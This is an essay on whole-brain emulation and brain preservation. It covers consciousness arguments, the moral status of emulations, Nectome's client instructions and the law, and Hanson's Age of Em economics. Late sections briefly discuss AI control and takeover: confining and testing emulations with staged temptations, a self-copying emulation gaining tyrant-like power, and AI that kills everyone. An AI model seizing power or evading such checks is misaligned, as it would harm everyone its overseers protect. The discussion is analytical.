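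The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough to produce a mind. In 1980, he imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. In a version close to an emulation, the man opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes that copies the firing of a Chinese speaker's neurons. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. Functionalists reply that the whole system might, and that nobody has reliable intuitions about a system with billions of valves. Searle also often pointed out that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. But a simulated calculator does add, and the dispute is about whether a mind is more like a storm or a calculator.

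Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts affect one another as a unified whole. An ordinary computer scores very low on this measure whatever program it runs, so an emulation on ordinary chips would have almost no experience, even if it talked like a person. A machine physically wired like a brain might have a great deal of experience. A client who accepts the theory has reason to specify the hardware in their instructions.

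Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness may depend on being alive, because brains evolved to keep a body running and their computing is tied to metabolism. This challenges Chalmers's starting point, because a chip that did everything a neuron does would have to reproduce the neuron's chemistry and upkeep as well as its signals, and might then be more like a living cell than a chip. Seth does not claim to have proved that computers cannot be conscious. Neither his argument nor Searle's rules out a conscious upload, but both give a client good reason to distrust anyone who promises one.

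An emulation would still be a stronger candidate for having feelings than a language model. A language model has learned from human text how people talk about pain and joy, so it could describe feelings fluently without having any. A faithful emulation would talk about pain because it was running copies of the circuits that make people talk about pain. Its reports would therefore be better evidence of feeling, at least for anyone who thinks the right organisation is enough to produce it. This advantage would shrink if engineers filled gaps in the scan by adjusting the emulation until it sounded like recordings of the dead person, because the emulation would then also have learned to imitate.

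### What others would owe it

*The Interests of Digital Minds*, a paper on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's website, explains moral status by contrasting a pyramid with a dog. Damaging a pyramid is wrong only because it matters to someone else. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, even if its owner dislikes dogs and gives permission. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that two beings can deserve different moral consideration only if they differ in some relevant way. Some possible AIs would not differ from humans in any such way, so they would deserve similar consideration.

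A good emulation fits this argument better than almost any other machine, since it would share a human being's memories and attachments. But someone who agrees with Seth will say the relevant difference is that the emulation is not alive. It is also not settled that consciousness is the right test. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong report that some philosophers deny that it is necessary for moral status, and that others think it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

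According to BioEdge, *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes that, while the question is unsettled, researchers should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. An experiment too cruel for a real mouse would then be too cruel for an emulated one. The rule is sensible for mice, because caution there does little harm, but it can do more harm when applied to people. If a court gave a dead man's estate to an emulation that felt nothing, his living children would lose the money for no one's benefit.

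Reducing Suffering's *Which computations do I care about?* argues that "suffering" has no precise definition in the way that "mass" does, so people partly choose which processes to count, and there may not always be a hidden fact to be cautious about. If so, better brain science will not settle every case, and people will have to decide the answers to some of Sandberg's questions.

The first emulations of a human brain are the most worrying, because they would probably go wrong and might produce something confused, frightened and unable to say so. Such a copy might be too damaged to count as the person who died, but it could still suffer, just as a patient with severe brain damage can. Engineers could at least pause it or switch off the neurons that carry pain, but they would first have to notice the problem, which would be hard if the fault also affected speech.

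In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says that death is bad partly because it permanently ends someone's experience and identity. An emulation destroyed and restored from a backup would lose only what happened since the backup, which Sandberg calls a "partial death". Losing an afternoon might be no worse than a night of heavy drinking, but losing twenty years would be close to real death. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* adds that emulations might need a right to run in real time, since one running too slowly could not hold a conversation with its family. They would also need protection against illegal copying.

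Copying causes the most trouble for voting. In a town of 10,000 voters, a single emulation could make 10,001 copies the night before an election and win it. The town could give each scanned person one vote to share among their copies, but a copy that had lived independently for thirty years would then have almost no say. The town could instead limit copying, but that would deny emulations a freedom to reproduce that other people have.

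Dividing resources raises a similar problem. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Bostrom describe "super-beneficiaries", beings that would get far more well-being than a human from the same resources. Uploaded people might gain some of this advantage. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish this from the idea, which they credit to the philosopher Shelly Kagan, that some beings have a higher moral status, so their interests count for more than a human's equal interests. Even if equal interests count equally, humans could lose out, because super-beneficiaries could claim most of the resources on the grounds that they would benefit more from them.

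Saad (2025) argues that developers who create AI systems with moral status would find it extremely hard to keep those systems safe while also treating them well. For example, the obvious way to check that a powerful emulation was harmless would be to confine it, edit it and run copies of it through staged temptations, and few people would accept that treatment for themselves.

### What clients can decide in advance

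Nectome deals with these questions by asking its clients. According to Harms, one interview checks that a client understands the risks and is able to consent. Others record the client's wishes about uploading, loss of custody and other matters. Clients can, for example, name countries that their remains must never enter, or ask to be cremated if war, tyranny or AI threatens something worse than death. Song has said that if Nectome ran out of money in some great upheaval, its last act would be to move clients who wanted preservation at all costs into permafrost and cremate the rest.

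It is much less clear who would be bound by these wishes. *The Right to Immediate Preservation* (McKenzie, Keberle and colleagues, 2025) explains that in American law a preserved client is dead and has made an anatomical gift. Some of its authors work for preservation organisations, but the court rulings it cites do favour such organisations. A California court upheld the arrangement in 1990. In a 2004 Florida case, the court rejected an alleged deathbed change of mind because it did not meet the legal requirements for witnesses. In 2010, an Iowa appeals court ruled that the organisation's rights overrode the burial wishes of relatives who had known about the plan. Mullock discusses an English dispute over JS, a 14-year-old girl who wanted cryopreservation against her father's wishes.

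The American rulings protect an organisation's right to keep a body. They do not show that anyone could make the organisation follow the client's uploading instructions a century later, when everyone who knew the client may be dead. The nonprofit that would have to follow those instructions did not yet exist when Harms visited.

Once an emulation is running, the client's instructions lose most of their force whichever view of identity is right. If the emulation is the client, it can change its mind, as any patient can on waking. If it is somebody new, the client had no right to consent on its behalf. A client can reasonably forbid or permit an upload, but cannot decide in advance what anyone may do to the person who wakes up. That person might also have trouble bringing a case in court. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying legal personhood to artificial intelligence, and an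 emulation's lawyers would have to argue that a copied human is not artificial intelligence.

Song hopes that the law will one day treat preserved people like patients in a medically induced coma. A carer that went out of business would then have to move them without interrupting their care, as a hospital would. This would make their storage much more secure, but it would conflict with Nectome's promise to cremate clients on request. Cremating a legal patient would start to look like killing them, and a court might forbid it.

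Some of Song's readers strongly want the option of cremation. One asked whether even a 2 percent chance that a hostile AI or government would revive people to torture them should make death preferable. Another, commenting on Song's post about preserving people before revival is possible, worried that a longer wait would make it more likely that strangers will hold a "copy-able version of my consciousness".

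Begley reported in 2019 that Sandberg's advisory board was to examine related problems, including how to ensure informed consent and what should happen if a government demanded access to someone's preserved memories. In her Long Now talk, Song compared such information to medical records and said that people should be able to have it destroyed if and when they wanted. A preserved person cannot choose when to do this, so they have to decide beforehand and rely on someone else to carry out the decision. Medical privacy is also a weak model because the American rules stop protecting a patient's records fifty years after death, and Nectome plans to store people for centuries. The cremation clause would help only if Nectome anticipated a government's demand and acted before officials arrived.

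## Emulated people, The Age of Em and the arrival of advanced AI

A client's instructions about uploading matter only if somebody eventually wants to wake the client up. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued that somebody might do so for commercial reasons, because emulated people, whom he calls ems, could do paid work very cheaply. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that ems arrive before any other AI that can match a human, and uses ordinary economics and social science to predict how they would live.

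In an interview with John Horgan, *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson named three technologies that emulation needs: cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and models of how each type of brain cell processes signals. He thought all three would probably be ready within about a century. Engineers could imitate the parts, as enthusiasts did with the 6502 chip, without understanding how those parts together produce a mind.

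### How copying lowers wages

Training a human programmer takes years and produces one programmer, but a trained em could be copied to as many computers as were available to run it. Hanson concludes that competition would push wages down to the cost of running an em.

As an invented example, suppose that running an em costs $2 an hour and that programmers earn $60. Maya, a gifted programmer, agrees to a scan. Her first em earns far more than it costs to run, so it is profitable to start more copies. Once 1,000 copies are looking for work, one offers to work for $50, which still leaves it $48 an hour. Another offers to work for $20. The bidding stops at, say, $2.10, because a copy that earns less than $2 cannot pay for its own computer. An employer who used to pay 1,000 programmers $60,000 an hour now pays $2,100, and the copies keep $100 of that between them after running costs.

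Ben does 90 percent as much work in an hour as Maya. His work is now worth $1.89, but he also costs $2 to run, so no employer will run him, even though such a small difference in ability would hardly have affected his career as a human. This is why Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred extremely productive people.

The example assumes that computers are plentiful and that nobody restricts copying. A chip shortage would raise the $2 floor, and a law limiting copies could keep wages well above it. Without such a law, employers could do what Scott Alexander describes in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). In his example, a firm gives one em a permanent holiday, makes a thousand copies of it each morning, works them for a day and then deletes them, so every copy remembers a life of leisure. Hanson expects that some ems won't mind this and that the economy will favour them.

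Typical ems would think about a thousand times faster than biological humans, and Hanson estimates that their economy would double roughly every month. Humans would lose their jobs but would start out owning most of the capital, so they would quickly become rich. After a year or two, which would feel like millennia to the ems, something else would replace this world, though Hanson does not claim to know what.

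### What a preserved person could expect

Hanson has a personal interest in the answer. He joined the cryonics organisation Alcor in 1995 and gave $5,000 to the prize that Song later won. Fight Aging!'s *Robin Hanson Donates $5,000 to the Brain Preservation Prize* quotes his reason, that people who die today could live again as ems if enough information about their brains survived. In the essay he wrote at the time, reposted as *OB Repost*, he argued that chemically fixed brains might keep that information for centuries without continual care. The writer Gwern records that in 2009 Hanson put the chances of conventional cryonics working at about 6 percent.

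In *The Age of EM* (2017), an issue of Alcor's magazine devoted to the book, Hanson predicts that consenting cryonics patients will probably be among the first people scanned, because early scanners are likely to destroy the brain, which would put off most living volunteers. He advises patients to accept emulation when it becomes possible instead of waiting for a repaired body.

However, being scanned first would not make someone worth copying. Hanson told Horgan that he was already too old to found a successful line of ems. Someone preserved at eighty and woken decades later would be in a worse position. If her outdated skills made her half as productive as Maya, she would earn $1.05 an hour but cost $2 an hour to run, and somebody would have to pay the difference of more than $8,300 a year. Retraining might not close the gap, because Maya could retrain too.

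Savings would help her more than skills. An em can cut its costs by running slowly, so even a small income would pay for some experience. If the $30,000 that Harms expects Nectome to put aside for each client's storage were available for this and earned 2 percent a year after inflation, the resulting $600 would pay for about twelve and a half days of experience a year. Investments would grow enormously faster in Hanson's boom, and she might be rich. But she would benefit only if somebody had kept investments for her, for example in a reliable trust, because a person who is legally dead cannot own any.

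The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted in 2018 that a later society would want such people. He compared them with Ötzi, whose body was found in an Alpine glacier in 1991 after more than 5,000 years. Brooks was sure that doctors would have revived Ötzi if they could, and that Italy would gladly have supported him for life in return for what he could tell historians. But ten thousand Ötzis would not have been ten thousand times as interesting. Brooks expected future people to revive celebrities, and perhaps their own parents and spouses, but not strangers. Greater wealth might not make them more generous, since today's rich countries would astonish an Elizabethan and still turn refugees away.

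Hanson has a partial answer in *We Don’t Have To Die* (Overcoming Bias, 2021), where he suggests that millions of revived people could organise to revive and protect one another. They would need money and legal rights, and somebody else would have to revive the first of them. Brooks's objection weakens if the wait is short, because a client's children may still be alive to pay. It is hardest to answer for someone who has waited centuries and has no descendants who remember them.

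### Disputes about Hanson's future

Alexander liked the book but thought the future it describes could be much worse than Hanson admits. Employers could keep ems on simulated stimulants, remove their interest in sex, or control the brain circuits that make work feel rewarding. The economy might eventually consist of creatures who think only about the task in front of them.

Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that this misunderstands what makes people productive. Breaks improve work, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and friendships and love affairs help people cooperate. He pointed out that Alexander, a full-time psychiatrist who also writes long essays, is the sort of person an em economy would copy more or less unchanged. That is a good argument about the first ems, but a commenter on the post identified a competitive pressure it does not remove. A version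 of Maya that did the same work with 10 percent less computing would cost $1.80 an hour to run, so it could charge $1.90 and take every job from the original. Any part of a mind that earned less than it cost to run would be at risk, and Hanson says he offers no long-term assurances.

The economist Bryan Caplan criticized other parts of the book, arguing in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, published on Bet On It, that owners might enslave ems and threaten them with pain. Hanson answers that threats work badly for creative jobs and don't motivate today's most productive people. Caplan replies that those people are free to quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who were not, built the bomb quickly. Economics alone cannot settle this dispute, because whether ems could quit would depend on their legal rights.

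Caplan also puts the odds that the arrival of ems would make the world economy double every month at one in a million. Hanson points out that growth jumped when people took up farming and then industry, even though those changes also faced obstacles. Caplan's doubts seem justified, since ems could design a factory in an afternoon but could not make its concrete set any faster. But the argument about wages does not depend on monthly doubling.

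Caplan's calculation about property is more troubling for preserved people, who would be even less able than living humans to defend what they own. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing humanity's wealth, the chance over one calendar year would be about 40 percent, because so many generations would pass. Hanson says he offered only a "reasonable hope" that humans would keep their property.

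### Whether AI has overtaken emulation

Hanson's scenario depends on ems arriving before other kinds of human-level AI. He had informally asked experienced AI researchers how far their fields had come in twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability. At that rate, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years in total. Alexander objected that formal surveys of hundreds of researchers gave less than fifty years, and that Hanson had not asked neuroscientists for a similar estimate about emulation. He added that engineers rarely succeed by copying biology in detail. The Wright brothers' aeroplane, for example, did not flap its wings. In the same issue of Alcor's magazine, the science-fiction writer David Brin called Hanson's thesis "easily falsifiable", because it would be wrong if any other kind of human-level AI arrived first.

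No AI can yet do almost every human job, but language models, which are not copies of anyone's brain, already do much programming and other office work. The best-known emulation is of a fly, and its walking is produced by a separate program. Hanson told Horgan that a scenario deserved a book if it had at least a 1 percent chance of happening. There may still be at least that much chance that ems will arrive before human-level AI, but that order no longer looks the most likely.

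Song's forecasts have changed a great deal. In her Long Now talk in 2020, she expected uploading to take about 70 years, until around 2090. One reader of JohnGreer's notes on the talk wished she had supported her optimism about exponential growth in more detail. By May 2023 she was discussing the possibility of uploading a human brain within five years, according to Foresight Institute's *AGI Risks & WBE Opportunities @ WBE Workshop 2023* (2023). She thought a scan of every synapse would take a year and cost less than $100 million.

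Her reason for the change was the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. She suggested that a transformer could learn how the brain's structure produces its behaviour, much as it learns the patterns of a language. Engineers would start with simpler brains and build a system that automatically adjusts each stage of the process when the final emulation behaves wrongly. She acknowledged that the system would also have to capture how a brain keeps changing as it learns.

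Less than eighteen months of the five years remain, and nobody has emulated a mouse. Another talk at the workshop suggests one reason the roundworm's wiring diagram has not been enough to reproduce its brain activity. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises Barry Bentley's report that, in the worm, synapses join only about 1 percent of the pairs of neurons whose activity is correlated. Some of the other pairs may influence each other through chemicals that drift between cells.

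Forecasts for AI are mostly much shorter than 70 years. The AI Futures Project, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow its development. The project's forecasters give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The AI researcher Ege Erdil, who is more cautious, gives a median date of 2040 for full automation in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026). That is still half a century earlier than Song's 2020 estimate. Her five-year date could still come true if AI took over the neuroscience, but emulations would then arrive after advanced AI.

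Hanson's economics of copying would still apply after this reversal. Maya, in the example, could also be a trained AI system that costs $2 an hour to run. Companies would copy it until the price of its work fell close to $2 an hour. Nobody would buy a slightly worse system, and human programmers would have to compete at the same price. People who owned computers or shares would do better than people who lived on wages.

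Much of the rest would not apply to AI workers, which need no sleep or holidays and may have no wish to retire. There is also less support for Hanson's hope that humans keep their property, since he based it partly on the social ties between ems and the people they were copied from.

For preserved people, the loss of the commercial motive matters most. At the Foresight Institute workshop, Jacob Cannell argued that emulated workers make economic sense only if scanning and running them costs no more in total than equally capable AI. If AI is cheaper, employers will have no need for preserved brains. Revival would then depend on relatives, charity, historical curiosity or money set aside in advance, and Brooks's question would be harder to avoid.

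### Emulation as a route to safer AI

AI safety may be another reason to build emulations. Many researchers fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a human's, could develop goals that nobody intended. An emulation would start with a human's values. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, invited about thirty researchers to the 2023 workshop to ask whether they could speed up emulation enough for it to help. The organisers said the plan could work only if AGI did not arrive very soon, a concerted effort would speed up emulation, and the hurry did not create new dangers.

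Song shares at least some of this interest, since her talk presented emulation as an opportunity alongside the risks of AGI. According to Harms, she also thinks that AI systems, including today's, deserve to be preserved and brought into the future just as people do. When Harms asked most of the Nectome team about AI's dangers and timing, their answers varied widely.

Opponents of emulation research worry that its intermediate results could be dangerous. Long before anyone could emulate a whole person, researchers would be able to emulate useful parts of how a brain works, such as the rules by which neurons learn. AI companies could use these to build more powerful systems that had no human values. An unfinished project could therefore do harm even if a finished emulation would have done great good, and the intermediate results would be hard to keep secret for years.

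If researchers use machine learning to fill gaps in the scan, the resulting program might behave like the original person for half a minute but gradually become something else, because it learns from experience in an inhuman way. Song's 2023 proposal is open to this objection because it relies on transformers to work out how a scanned brain behaves.

Rapid progress in AI weakens both sides of the argument. Companies that have made this progress without copying the brain have less to gain from a partial emulation. And an emulation that arrived in 2040 or 2090 would probably be too late to be the first powerful digital mind.

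A complete emulation could be dangerous too. Human values have not stopped people from becoming tyrants, and a person who could think a thousand times faster than everyone else, copy themselves and edit their own mind would have more power than any tyrant in history. In Alcor's magazine, Brin proposes having many AIs compete and hold one another to account, as companies, courts and politicians do. He thinks ems could help humanity keep pace with other AIs. But ems would be a poor check on one another if most were copies of the same person.

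### Harms on preservation and the rush to build AI

Without accounting for AI, Harms gave Nectome a 25 percent chance of transforming its field over the next half-century, a 35 percent chance of modest success and a 40 percent chance of falling apart. Harms largely set these estimates aside because AI made it impossible to forecast more than a few years ahead.

In a second essay, Harms considers four futures and argues that preservation is worth buying no matter what AI does. Harms discloses at the start that Nectome paid for the essay. Harms had also already bought two of the company's discount cards.

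If AI soon cures most diseases, preservation could save people who would otherwise die just before the cures arrive. Harms thinks they might wake nearer to 2050 than 2350. If AI kills everyone, preserved people die as well, and Harms admits that Nectome then matters very little. Harms adds that caring for loved ones would still be worthwhile, and that an AI might keep a few preserved humans as historical records or to trade with aliens. If AI development slows, the usual case for preservation applies. In a messier future, fixed bodies could survive power cuts and Nectome's collapse, and the cremation clause would cover the worst cases.

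The case is strongest for someone who is already dying and expects AI to transform medicine a few years too late to save them. It is much weaker for a healthy buyer, because Harms's cards do not make a preservation free until 2036. By then, on the AI Futures Project's dates, AI may have made the service unnecessary or caused a catastrophe that left no one able to use it. The catastrophe argument also gives little support to Nectome in particular, because people can care for one another without spending $250,000.

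Harms's most original claim is that preservation could make people less reckless about AI. More than 7,000 people die every hour, and some who want faster AI argue that each hour of delay therefore means thousands of avoidable deaths. Harms worries that if rushing to build AI looked like the only hope, Sam Altman might act recklessly to save a child with cancer, or Xi Jinping to save himself if he were dying. Preservation would give them another hope. Even if Nectome reached its target of thousands of preservations a year, it would preserve only a tiny fraction of the roughly 60 million people who die annually, so preservation would have to reduce recklessness by changing how people feel.

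Altman is not an encouraging example, since he put down a deposit with Nectome in 2018 and then led OpenAI through years of racing to build more powerful AI. One case proves little, though, especially as he had many other reasons to build AI. Harms has signed up with Alcor and wants AI development to slow down, but warning about AI is Harms's job, so that case also proves little. A survey could compare cryonics members with similar people who have made no such plans. It might find the opposite effect, because someone whose wife has been preserved has a strong reason to want the technology that could revive her to arrive sooner.
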